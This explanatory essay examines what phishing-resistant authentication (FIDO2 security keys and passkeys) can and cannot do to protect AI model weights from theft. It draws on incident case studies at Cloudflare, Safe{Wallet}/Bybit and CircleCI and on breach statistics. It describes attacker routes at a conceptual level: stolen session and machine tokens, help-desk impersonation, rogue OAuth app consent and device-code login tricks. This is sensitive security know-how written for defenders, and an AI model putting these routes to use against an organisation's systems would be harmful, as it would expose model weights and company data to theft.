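# What phishing-resistant authentication cannot stop in protecting AI model weights

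## What a phishing-resistant login proves, and what it takes on trust

Phishing is tricking a person into handing over a usable login. Phishing-resistant authentication protects against this with a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. The key is usually stored on a security key, a small device that signs login requests when its owner touches it, or on a phone or laptop, where it is called a passkey. Companies that build large AI models have a particular reason to want this protection because some of their employees can access the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model without its developer.

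A phishing-resistant login shows a server only that a certain key signed a certain request a moment ago. Most of what an intruder would want to do comes later, when the server relies on other data and no longer requires the key. How well strong login protects weights therefore depends on what lies between the login and the weight files.

### The weights and the two ways to reach them

Weights are ordinary data. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, says that after training they are stored in "what amounts to a single computer file" somewhere in the lab, and treats access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model. Both claims are somewhat oversimplified. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND claim only that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a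 tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief would still need chips and compatible software to run it.

The weights are also kept in more than one place. Training servers hold the current weights in their chips' memory and periodically save copies to storage, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The finished version is also in storage, often alongside earlier versions. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, must load the weights before they can compute anything, and a company with many customers runs many of these servers, some in other firms' data centres. Someone could copy all or part of the weights from any of these places.

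A stolen copy is also more dangerous than the same model behind its developer's website. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards in deployed systems are in the weights. A thief can therefore try to train them away. He also has none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons for caution.

People and machines reach weights by different paths. An engineer starts at an endpoint, her laptop or workstation, and logs in at the company's identity provider, the system that checks a person's login and confirms their identity to other services. Most large companies use single sign-on, in which one login at the identity provider opens many services. The cloud service that stores the weights accepts this confirmation, opens a session, and sends her computer a session token, a piece of data that stands in for the login until it expires.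 The session carries a role, a named set of permissions that determines whether the storage system will release the file. The security key is used only at the identity provider, so an intruder who can join the path after that step doesn't need it.

When an inference server restarts or a training job resumes after a fault, it has to fetch the weights without a person logging in. It presents a machine credential instead, which is a key or token that belongs to a program, server or build system. Giving every employee a security key would not change this. An intruder who obtains a server's credential, or runs his own code on that server, can read whatever the server can read. Strong login helps indirectly, by protecting the accounts of the administrators who create machine credentials and decide what each may open.

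### The login step by step

FIDO2, the set of standards behind phishing-resistant login, has two parts. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains WebAuthn, which governs the exchange between a website and a browser. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, maintains the part that connects the browser to the security key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is the current draft of WebAuthn and builds on a version that W3C finished in August 2026.

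Before an engineer can log in with a security key, she has to register it. She proves who she is by some other means, and the server sends her browser a long random number, called the challenge. When she touches the security key, it creates a new pair of keys for this one site and account. The private key stays in the device, and the public key goes to the server. The server stores the public key against her account only if the reply contains the challenge, names the address the server expects, and records a touch. Someone who steals the server's list of public keys can't use them to log in. The device can also send an attestation, a signed statement of its make and model, so that a company can insist on hardware it trusts.

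From then on each login runs as follows.

1. The engineer opens the login page and the server generates a new random challenge. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, which is far beyond guessing, and its sample code uses 32.
2. Her browser writes a short record, C. It contains the type of operation, the challenge, and the true address of the page that is open. The page itself has no way to edit that address.
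3. The browser passes a fingerprint of C (its SHA-256 hash) to the security key, with the name of the site that the login is for. It lets a page ask only for keys that belong to that page's own site.
4. The engineer touches the device. Some companies also require a PIN or a fingerprint, which the device checks itself.
5. The device picks the private key for that site and signs. In symbols, signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)), where ‖ joins two strings and A is a block of data from the device: a hash of the site's name, flags for the touch and the PIN, and a counter that can expose a cloned device.
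6. The server looks up the public key for her account and verifies the signature. It also checks that C contains the challenge it just sent and its own address, and that A contains the hash of its own name.

If every check passes, the engineer is logged in. W3C's walk-through ends with the server doing whatever it would do after any successful login, such as setting "authentication cookies". Those cookies are the session token. The cryptography has finished by this point, and a site that uses this login may issue the same sort of token as a site that asks for a password.

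### Why a relay defeats a one-time code and fails against a security key

Suppose an attacker registers a web address one letter different from that of the company's login page and sends the engineer a link. The link opens a relay, a page that passes everything she types to the genuine site and shows her whatever that site returns.

If the company uses passwords and six-digit codes, the attack works. She types her password, and the relay enters it on the genuine page. When that page requests a code, the relay shows her the same request. She types in the code from her phone, and the relay forwards it while it is still valid. The code doesn't show where she typed it, so the genuine server cannot distinguish the relay from the engineer. It accepts the code and sends back a session token, which the relay keeps. She may notice nothing, because the relay can keep showing her genuine pages.

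Now suppose she has a security key. The relay can fetch a real challenge from the genuine server and pass it to her browser, but it must request the login under a site's name. If it uses its own name, the login fails because, as the FIDO Alliance (2022) explains in its security analysis, the device either has no key for the fraudulent site or uses one that differs from the key the company has on record. If it uses the company's name, the browser rejects the request. Even if a faulty device signed anyway, the signed record would contain the misspelt address, and the genuine server would reject it. The relay cannot correct the address afterwards, since the signature covers it. The outcome does not depend on whether the engineer spotted the wrong letter.

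NIST, the US standards agency, calls this property verifier name binding. Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4* explains it as a login that responds only to the domain name registered beforehand. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues), which NIST published in final form in July 2025, requires phishing resistance at the highest of its three assurance levels.

A more powerful relay can still succeed in principle. An attacker who controls the engineer's network connection and has a fraudulent certificate for the company's real address could relay her login while her browser correctly shows that address. According to the FIDO Alliance, such a relay fails if the server uses channel binding, which ties the login to one particular encrypted connection, or if the user confirms the transaction on the device. Both measures are optional. But the attack requires a compromised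 certificate authority or a leaked private key for the company's certificate, which makes it much harder than sending someone a link. If the site still accepts a one-time code as a fallback, the attacker has a much easier option, which is to tell the engineer on a fake page that her security key is not working and ask for a code instead.

### One engineer, one working day

The table shows the difference between a login and the tokens used in its place over an invented engineer's whole day. Companies configure logins and tokens differently, but the proportions are typical.

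| Time | What she does | Does she touch the key? | What the server accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Signs in at the identity provider | Yes | A fresh signature; the provider then issues a session token |
| 9:05 | Opens mail, chat and the code repository | No | The identity provider's word, then a separate session token for each service |
| 9:30 | Starts the cloud provider's command-line tool | No | The morning's session; the cloud issues a temporary token for her role, which the tool saves on the laptop |
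| 10:00 | Reads a saved copy of a model's weights from storage for a test | No | The temporary token |
| 11:30 | Allows a note-taking application to read her documents | No | Her session; the application receives a token of its own |
| 14:00 | Submits a training job that will run overnight | No | Her token for the submission, a machine credential for the job |
| 16:00 | Changes who may read a storage folder | Only if the company demands a fresh login here | A fresh signature, or merely the session |
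| 18:30 | Closes the laptop | No | Any token that has not yet expired still works |

She touches the key once, or twice at a careful company. The row that matters most for weights is the one at ten o'clock, when a copy of the weights leaves storage and the only proof on offer is a token that the command-line tool wrote to her laptop half an hour earlier. A program running under her account can usually read what the tool can read. If it copies the token to another machine, the storage system will in most set-ups serve that machine as well. (Some newer systems bind a session to one device, which stops the copying but not malware that works from the device itself.)

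The note-taking application now holds a delegated token, which lets it act for her in another application without her logging in each time. She may soon forget about the token, but it may last for months, and it sits on the servers of a company whose security her employer does not manage.

The FIDO Alliance already recognizes these limits. It sorts the attacks that end in someone impersonating a user into six classes. Phishing is an example of the first, and attacks on sessions that the user has already authenticated form a separate class. The Alliance predicts that once countermeasures against the first class are common, attackers will probably move to another, and it notes that success in any one class is enough. The remedy it offers against an intruder who takes over the session after a successful login is transaction confirmation, in which the security key shows the user on its own display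 exactly what she is about to approve and signs that. The Alliance acknowledges that a device may have no such display. A plain USB key has none, so an engineer who touches it approves whatever her browser sent.

### What the login takes on trust

The FIDO Alliance lists six assumptions behind its security goals in a document that W3C also refers readers to for a security analysis of WebAuthn. Three of them concern the user's device. The operating system must separate programs and accounts as advertised, applications must be able to set up secure connections, and the device and the software involved in the login must act as a "trustworthy agent" of the user. If there is malicious code on the device, the FIDO Alliance promises "only very limited guarantees". Malware that replaces the software between browser and key can start a login with any key on the device and wait for the owner to touch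 it, which she will do out of habit. The private key should stay secret, so she may regain full control of her keys once she removes the malware, unlike with a stolen password. By then, however, an intruder who wanted a file has already had a logged-in session in which to take it.

The login also relies on the server that checks it. Anyone who can write to the server's database of registrations can add their own key to the engineer's account and then pass the phishing-resistant login as that engineer. The FIDO Alliance puts preventing this outside the scope of its specifications, but notes that each site has a separate key pair, so a break-in at one site doesn't affect the user's accounts at others. Single sign-on removes most of that protection, because only the identity provider checks the signature. The mail system, code repository and cloud storage rely on its statement that the user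 logged in. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, therefore applies the same requirements to identity providers as to any other party that checks logins. A flaw in the identity provider, or a forged statement in its name, can give an attacker access to every service that relies on it, whatever device employees use to log in.

The six assumptions barely address the user's honesty. The FIDO Alliance does note that protection is limited when people deliberately plug their key into an untrusted machine, such as a public kiosk. But an employee who logs in properly in order to copy the weights breaks no assumption. Of the document's sixteen security goals, transaction non-repudiation comes closest to covering this case, because it would make it hard for her to deny afterwards what she had signed. The login correctly identifies her. Whether she should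 be reading that file today is a matter for her role, the people who watch the logs, and two-person authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action.

Enrolment is a weak point, because a key is only as good as the identity check that preceded it. W3C's example of registration starts with a user who may be logged in by "a legacy username and password", and all its later guarantees hold "under the assumption that a registration ceremony is completed securely". The FIDO Alliance describes an attack in which a fake site persuades a user to disclose enough of her other credentials for the attacker to register his own device in her name at the genuine site. It again treats such disclosures as out of scope, and warns sites that a key's initial strength is no better than the identity check at registration. An employer can do better than a password. In one method W3C sketches,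 the company mails each new employee a key it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN by another channel.

People sometimes lose their keys. WebAuthn has no protocol for backing up a private key, so W3C advises sites to let each user register several devices. An employee who loses all of them still has to get back to work, so there will be a help desk or a reset form, and an attacker who gets through it by impersonating the employee receives a genuine key. Some passkeys avoid this problem because a vendor's cloud account copies them between a person's devices, but the login then depends on that account as well. In W3C's examples, consumers use this kind of passkey and employees use keys that stay on one device.

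Finally, the login relies on software and hardware that other people make. The FIDO Alliance assumes that the security key and its cryptography have no unknown weaknesses. It acknowledges that certification may catch some bad devices, but that black-box testing cannot catch them all and a full examination of the internals may cost more than it is worth. For model weights, I would worry more about everything else an engineer installs than about the key.

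Phishing-resistant login is designed on the assumption that an employee's device is uncompromised, but her browser extensions, code packages and desktop applications all run on that device. Her company's suppliers also hold delegated tokens to the company's data. The FIDO Alliance treats malicious software on the user's device as outside its responsibility, which is reasonable for the designer of a login standard.

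### The public record on stolen weights

Nobody has yet shown that an attacker has reached a model's weights by any of these routes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. News outlets do not appear to have reported a confirmed case since then, though that is weaker evidence than a review. An unconfirmed or undisclosed theft could still have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and one that does may prefer not to announce it.

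The closest thing to a theft on the 2026 record is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, warned that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. It copies some of what a model can do by putting questions to it. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so better employee logins have no effect on distillation.

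The clean record is weak evidence that the defences work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and judges that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. RAND grades the protection of weights in five levels, against five classes of attacker. According to *Certified Safe*, RAND found current practice inadequate in 2024 and doubted that even large investments would hold off the best-resourced states.

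The evidence on how someone might take weights past a strong login therefore has to come from similar cases. Some are intrusions at AI companies that did not reach the weights. These involve the right kind of target, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the intruder could have gone further, or wanted to. Others are completed thefts of money, email or source code from other organisations, by routes that would also lead to weights. These show a whole attack succeeding, but the victim may have protected its assets better or worse than an AI company protects its models.

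## Cloudflare, 2022 to 2025: security keys stopped the phishing and intruders used stolen tokens

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, and it has published unusually detailed accounts of attacks on itself. By the summer of 2022 it had issued a security key to every employee and required it for every application. Intruders have since taken data from it twice, both times without needing an employee's key. The accounts need some care because Cloudflare sells several of the products it credits in them, and an outside firm, CrowdStrike, independently assessed only one of the three attacks described here, the 2023 intrusion.

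### July 2022: a relay by text message

On 20 July 2022, somebody registered a web address that combined the names of Cloudflare and Okta, its identity provider. Less than forty minutes later, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages linking to that address in under a minute (Cloudflare, 2022). Some messages went to personal phones and some to employees' relatives.

The link opened a copy of the Okta login page. When someone entered a username and password, the page immediately sent the credentials to the attacker through Telegram, then asked for a one-time code. This was a relay attack, and the attacker presumably entered the victims' details on the real page by hand.

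Three employees entered their passwords on the fake page. The attacker tried them on the real login page but could not log in, because Okta also required a signature from a security key. Cloudflare could later identify these attempts in its logs because each had a correct password and a failed second step. Nobody at the company used one-time codes, so the fake page could not collect anything else useful.

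Employees first reported the messages to the security team within about a minute, and two minutes later the team confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake page's address. The hosting firm took the page down at 23:26, and Cloudflare had reset the leaked passwords by 23:37. Cloudflare encourages reports even though more than 90 percent of those its security team receives are false alarms. It did not reprimand the three employees whose passwords leaked.

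Twilio, a communications company, disclosed in August 2022 that a very similar attack had compromised it. Cloudflare does not describe how Twilio's employees logged in, so the two companies can't be treated as a natural experiment.

The fake page also had a last step that no employee reached. After an employee entered the code, the page would have downloaded AnyDesk, a remote-control program. With it, the attacker could have worked inside sessions the employee had already opened. Cloudflare says its endpoint software would have blocked the installation, which is plausible but was not tested in the attack.

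### November 2023: four credentials that nobody changed

In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta's systems and took credentials belonging to its customers. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, by Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, reports that on 18 October Cloudflare discovered that somebody had used an authentication token stolen from Okta to get into Cloudflare's Okta account. Cloudflare's security team contained that attack quickly. Okta, in a statement quoted in CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, says that it notified customers on 19 October and advised them to rotate their credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working.

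Cloudflare had thousands to replace and missed four. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company wrongly believed that these four were not in use. They were machine credentials:

- a token for Moveworks, an outside service, that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and bug database
- an account for Smartsheet, another outside application, with administrator rights over the bug database
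- an account that could read the source code
- an account for a separate cloud environment with no customer data in it

The intruder began testing the stolen credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after the first attack. Attempts to log in to Cloudflare's Okta account and customer dashboard failed. The next day, the intruder used the Moveworks token to pass Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter the wiki and the bug database. No employee logged in at any point, so no one had to touch a security key.

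He then searched the wiki for a way further in, using words such as "secret" and "token". He read 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug tickets. Some of the tickets were about ways to bypass multi-factor login (login that needs a second proof besides a password), and others were about Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach. On 16 November he created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare shut off the Smartsheet one. On 22 November he installed a remote-control program called Sliver on the Atlassian server. Over the next day he viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies left its network, but assumed that they had.

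An automated alert ended the intrusion after eight days. At 15:58 on 23 November the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, and the security team received the alert two minutes later. The team disabled that account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23, and removed Sliver the next day.

Prince and colleagues credit the security keys, along with access rules and firewalls, with stopping the intruder from reaching many other systems, including those that build and release Cloudflare's software. They found no evidence that the intruder had reached the company's global network, customer databases or AI models. They believe a state was behind the attack and wanted lasting access to the network. If they are right, a state-backed intruder with valid credentials failed to get beyond a few systems in eight days, partly because nearly everything else required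 a key.

Cloudflare afterwards replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems, which occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. Changing four more credentials in October would have prevented the intrusion. Credentials that expired automatically after a day would also have prevented it, without anyone having to remember that they existed.

### August 2025: the chatbot's token

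Cloudflare kept its support cases in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The chat window on its website was run by Drift, a product of the company Salesloft, and Drift was connected to Salesforce. Such connections rely on delegated tokens, usually issued under the OAuth standard. Somebody broke into Salesloft and stole these tokens for many of its customers at once. More than 700 organisations lost data, according to SC Media (2025).

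Cloudflare (2025) reconstructs what the intruder did with the stolen token. He first entered on 12 August. Over the following days he listed what the database contained, studied how support staff handle cases, and checked how much data he could request before hitting the system's limits. On 16 August he counted the cases. The next morning he started a bulk export from a new internet address, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the record of the export job.

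Security keys played no part in the theft, because Salesforce received a valid token from an application it had permission to serve. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export. Salesloft had cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not realise then that this concerned it.

The damage was limited because the intruder took only the text of support cases, not the attachments. But customers sometimes paste passwords and tokens into support requests, and when Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 working credentials for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Cloudflare suspects that the intruder was collecting credentials for later attacks. Three days before first getting in, the intruder had used a program that scans for secrets to test a Cloudflare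 customer's token, which was invalid.

Two of the measures Cloudflare now recommends would probably have stopped the export. The first is to accept an integration's token only from its owner's known internet addresses, since the thief used his own servers. The second is an alert on large exports, but because the export took three minutes, the alert would have had to block the transfer automatically to be of much use.

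The risk that a connection like Drift's poses to model weights depends mainly on what its token can read. A chatbot has no need to read the storage that holds the weights, and a company can check that its token doesn't allow this. Some tools that engineers connect to their cloud accounts do need that access.

### Do attackers move to other routes?

The three attacks on Cloudflare are weak evidence of displacement, in which attackers who fail at one route turn to another, although they fit the pattern. Cloudflare attributes the 2023 intrusion to a state and the 2025 theft to a group it calls GRUB1, and nothing connects either to the people who sent the text messages. The most direct evidence is from 14 and 15 November 2023, when one intruder failed to get in through Okta's login page and used machine credentials instead.

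Larger collections of breaches might show more. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated during 2025. It gives the share of cases that began with each method of entry, among those where investigators could identify one. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers and police forces. These took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon counts a breach only when it can confirm that an unauthorized party obtained data, and its figures on first access leave out mistakes and misuse by insiders.

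| How the intruder first got in | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% | 31% |
| Deceiving someone in a live exchange, mostly by voice | 11% | 23% | 6% |
| Phishing | 6% (email only) | 15% (email only) | 16% |
| Using stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Through another organisation | 5% | 17% | counted separately |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% | left out |

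The cloud column is probably the most relevant to weights, which developers often keep in cloud storage. Software flaws account for few of the initial intrusions in that column, and most of the rest involve deceiving people, using their credentials, or coming in through a supplier.

Email phishing has fallen in Mandiant's cases, from 22% in 2022 to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, writes in his summary *M-Trends 2026* that this happened because automated controls improved and attackers turned to the telephone. Attackers have a reason to prefer the telephone, since the median success rate in phishing simulations that Verizon analysed was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email, though this comes from only 35 campaigns. But the controls Kutscher means may be mail filters as much as login controls, and his figures don't separate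 the two.

Figures like these can show which methods successful intruders used in a given year, but they are much worse at showing why the mix changed. One reason is that a method's share can rise simply because breaches by other methods fell. Suppose that a group of companies suffers 100 breaches a year, 20 by phishing and 30 through software flaws. The companies adopt security keys, which prevent 15 of the phishing breaches, and every attacker who fails gives up. Software flaws now account for 30 of 85 breaches, or 35%, a rise of five points even though no attacker switched to them.

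The categories also change from year to year. Verizon's figure for exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in one year, while stolen credentials fell to 13% and no longer ranked first. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon attributes part of the fall to counting pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, as a separate category. Mandiant also changed its social engineering categories in the 2026 edition of its report.

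The rise in exploited flaws also has other explanations, which have little to do with how employees log in. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical known flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw on average seven days before its maker releases a fix.

Strong login is also probably too rare to change the totals. Verizon found that only 23% of the suppliers and service providers it examined, which other companies rely on, had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. If many companies have trouble with a second factor of any kind, attackers can find plenty of victims without having to get past security keys.

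The answer also depends on whether one counts only the first step of an attack or every step. Verizon found that stolen credentials were the way in for 13% of breaches, but the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that they appear somewhere in 39% of the same breaches. Sophos (2026), a security firm, traces 67% of attacks in its own cases to compromised identity, which includes password guessing, phishing and stolen tokens. An intruder who gets in through a server flaw often needs someone's credentials afterwards, and strong login on internal systems can still stop him then, as it did at Cloudflare in 2023.

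A test of displacement would compare similar companies with and without mandatory security keys, and would count failed attempts as well as breaches. The existing data support a narrower claim, that attackers who want to get around multi-factor login have found ways to do it and use them often. Mandiant describes groups that prefer stealing session tokens to guessing passwords, because the token often keeps working after the user logs out and triggers no second check.

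### Four ways around the key that start at the login

Some of these methods need neither malware nor a supplier breach. They exploit the exceptions a company makes for its own employees, and the company can close each with a rule of its own.

The first exception is the fallback to a one-time code. Besides showing the employee a false error message, a relay can pose to the genuine site as an old browser that doesn't support security keys, and in some set-ups the identity provider will then offer a weaker method. The identity provider can prevent this with a policy that refuses weaker methods for these accounts, whatever browser appears to be in use. Cloudflare's 2022 result depended on this as much as on the keys, because the three employees who typed their passwords into the fake page would presumably have typed in a code too if they had been using codes.

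A strict policy means more calls to the help desk about lost keys. Mandiant tracks UNC3944, a group that specialises in faking such calls and overlaps with the one that news reports call Scattered Spider. Its callers impersonate employees and ask the help desk to reset passwords and change multi-factor settings. The help desk needs a check that callers cannot get past by persuasion, such as ringing back on the number in the personnel file or asking the employee's manager to confirm her identity on a video call. For employees who can read weights, a company might require an in-person visit and a second staff member's approval before any reset. The spare keys that W3C recommends also make genuine calls rare, so suspicious ones stand out.

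An intruder with a stolen session token can keep his access after the token expires if the account's settings page lets anyone with an open session add a security key. He adds his own key and can then pass the phishing-resistant login whenever he likes. The intruder at Cloudflare did something similar in 2023 when he used the Smartsheet account to create a normal-looking user. A company can prevent this by requiring a signature from an existing key before accepting a new one. It can also use attestation to reject devices it did not issue, and make new keys wait a day or two before they give access to anything sensitive. It should tell the employee about the new key through a separate channel, so that she can object before the wait ends.

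The last method is the hardest for the victim to recognise, because the site and the login are genuine. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6040 telephoned employees and persuaded them to authorize an application to read their company's data. The application looked like a legitimate product, but the attackers controlled it. When an employee approves such an application, the service issues a delegated token to whoever runs it. Phishing-resistant login does not prevent this, because the employee logs in at the correct address. In several cases the group then exported data in bulk, much as the Drift thief did some months later.

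A variant uses the short codes that let people log in on a television or a command-line tool. The attacker starts a login on his own machine, receives a code, and persuades the employee to enter it on the genuine page. When she touches her security key, his machine gets the logged-in session.

Mandiant recommends countering the application trick by not letting ordinary users approve unverified applications, so that an administrator has to review each one first. A company can also switch off code-based login for everyone who doesn't need it. Both measures are somewhat inconvenient, and engineers who like to try new tools will complain about them.

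### What the move costs an attacker

Strong login can be worth paying for even if attackers could get around it, because the other routes may cost them too much. An attacker will try a route when p × V > c, where p is his chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, and c is what the attempt costs. Security keys bring p close to zero for ordinary phishing, which was also the cheapest route. He gives up if no other route satisfies the inequality.

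V is modest for many criminals. Verizon puts the median ransom payment at $139,875 and finds that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. If the median is typical, a successful attack brings in about 0.31 × $139,875, or roughly $43,000, before the attacker pays his helpers, though a few very large ransoms make the true average higher. The text messages of July 2022 cost little because one web page and a list of phone numbers reached 76 people in a minute, and the attacker could reuse much of the page against other companies. A phone call takes a fluent speaker some time and reaches one person, and the help-desk worker who answers may remember it. Stolen session tokens are for sale, but Mandiant notes that they lose much of their value as soon as they expire or their owner replaces them, so short sessions give the buyer little time to use them.

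The attackers who drop out rely on low-effort methods used in bulk: they send phishing messages to thousands of addresses, buy old password lists, or are amateurs using a ready-made relay. There are many of them, so a security team that no longer has to chase them has more time for the remaining alerts.

The Drift theft is the best evidence that switching from phishing to stolen tokens doesn't always make an attack harder. One break-in at Salesloft exposed data from more than 700 organisations, so the effort per victim may well have been lower than for phishing. However, a thief who breaks into a supplier reaches only that supplier's customers, and only the data its tokens can read. This suits someone who collects credentials from any organisation. Someone who wants the weights of one particular model has a much narrower search, because he has to find a supplier that serves that developer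 and whose token reaches the right storage.

Moving between systems also takes time and leaves traces. The 2023 intruder at Cloudflare had valid credentials from the start, yet he spent eight days reading, searching and trying systems he could not get into, until he changed an administrators' group and set off an alarm. Criminals who get stuck like this can usually find an easier victim, but an intruder who wants one company's weights cannot. If he works for a state, V may be so large that having to break into a supplier or wait a few months hardly affects the decision.

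## Safe{Wallet}, 2025: malware that used an engineer's open cloud session

Safe{Wallet} is a service for holding cryptocurrency in multisig wallets, which pay out only after several people have each signed the payment with their own key. Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, used it for a store of currency that it otherwise kept offline, and required at least three signers for each payment. On 21 February 2025, thieves took 401,347 units of the currency ether from that store, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The ether was worth about 1.5 billion dollars. Within a week, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

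The thieves infected the laptop of a developer at Safe, the company behind the wallet, and used the developer's open Amazon Web Services (AWS) session to change a file in cloud storage. Investigators found no sign that the thieves had broken into Bybit itself. Many companies keep model weights in similar storage, which their engineers reach through similar sessions. The main difference is that the thieves needed write access, while someone stealing weights needs only read access.

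### From a downloaded project to a changed file

Safe hired Mandiant to investigate and published a preliminary report on 6 March 2025. The attackers had deleted their malware and cleared the laptop's command history, which left gaps in the evidence.

The developer's Mac was infected on 4 February, when the developer downloaded what looked like a program for simulating stock investments. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's description of the developer as one of very few employees with higher access. The program was packaged for Docker, a tool that runs software in a partly isolated environment called a container, and it contacted a web address registered two days earlier. How the attackers contacted the developer is unknown. Mandiant attributes the attack to a group it calls UNC4899 and the FBI calls TraderTraitor. The group had previously used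 Telegram to ask developers at cryptocurrency exchanges for help with a faulty Docker project.

The attackers were inside Safe's AWS account by 5 February, according to *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction of the attack by the security company Elastic. They spent most of the next two weeks exploring the account, keeping to the developer's working hours so that their activity would look normal. On 19 February, at 15:29:25 UTC, they replaced a file of JavaScript, the code that a web page runs in its visitor's browser. The exact time comes from forensic findings quoted in Richardson (2025), *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*.

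Anyone who opened Safe's website now loaded the attackers' code, but it acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and from one address the attackers controlled. Two days later, Bybit's staff prepared a transfer. The page displayed the payment they expected while their signing devices received a different one, and they approved it without checking the full details there, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Sygnia, which investigated the theft, found that someone put clean files back two minutes afterwards, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

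The Safe Ecosystem Foundation reported that outside reviewers found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or the website's source code. The copy in storage differed from the code Safe's developers had written.

Bybit could trace stolen funds because cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger. Its chief executive said in early March that more than 77 percent of the funds were still traceable, although he and his partners had frozen only 3 percent. A developer whose weights were stolen would have no such ledger showing where they went.

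### What the second factor did and did not do

Safe's AWS account required a new multi-factor login every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. Published reports do not specify whether the developer's second factor was an app code or a security key, and Elastic lists the exact set-up as unknown.

Phishing-resistant authentication would not have protected the stolen session. A temporary AWS credential consists of an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, and anyone who has all three can use the role's permissions until the credential expires. A company can set AWS rules that check whether a session began with a second factor and how long ago, but a stolen copy of the credential also passes that check. If the developer had logged in with a FIDO2 security key, AWS would still have issued a credential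 of this kind, and the malware could have read it from the laptop.

The second factor did stop the attackers when they tried to register their own MFA device on the developer's account. That device would have outlasted the stolen sessions.

The accounts disagree about when the failed attempt happened. Elastic puts it after the attackers' first use of live tokens, while CryptoSlate describes the tokens as their way around the failure. An AWS rule slightly supports CryptoSlate's order. Since April 2023, AWS has required users who already have an MFA device and work with long-lasting access keys to use that device before adding another (AWS, 2023). An intruder with only the developer's long-lasting keys would have failed this check, but one with a session that began with a second factor might have passed it. However, the AWS notice does not mention Safe, which may have had stricter rules of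 its own.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) describes two similar thefts by the same group, which Mandiant investigated between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Each cost an unnamed organisation several million dollars. At the organisation that used AWS, the attackers found long-lasting keys on an employee's computer. Sensitive work required temporary credentials, which employees could obtain only with a second factor, and adding a new MFA device required approval from an existing one. The attackers then probably stole the employee's session cookies, which they used to replace JavaScript files in cloud storage.

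The other organisation used Google's cloud. The attackers triggered login requests there, but the legitimate users never approved them. The attackers then discovered that their stolen account had administrator rights over the project, so they switched off the MFA requirement and turned it back on once they were in. An account that can read weights should therefore not be able to change the login rules that apply to it.

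### CircleCI, December 2022

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies' software, so it stores many of their credentials. On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop. According to Malwarebytes' *CircleCI* (2023), the company admitted that its antivirus software did not detect the malware, but never explained how it got onto the laptop.

The malware stole a cookie for a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login. The attackers used it from a remote location to pose as the engineer. CircleCI noticed suspicious activity on 29 December, 13 days after the infection, and began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December. SecurityWeek dates the discovery of the stolen session to 4 January 2023.

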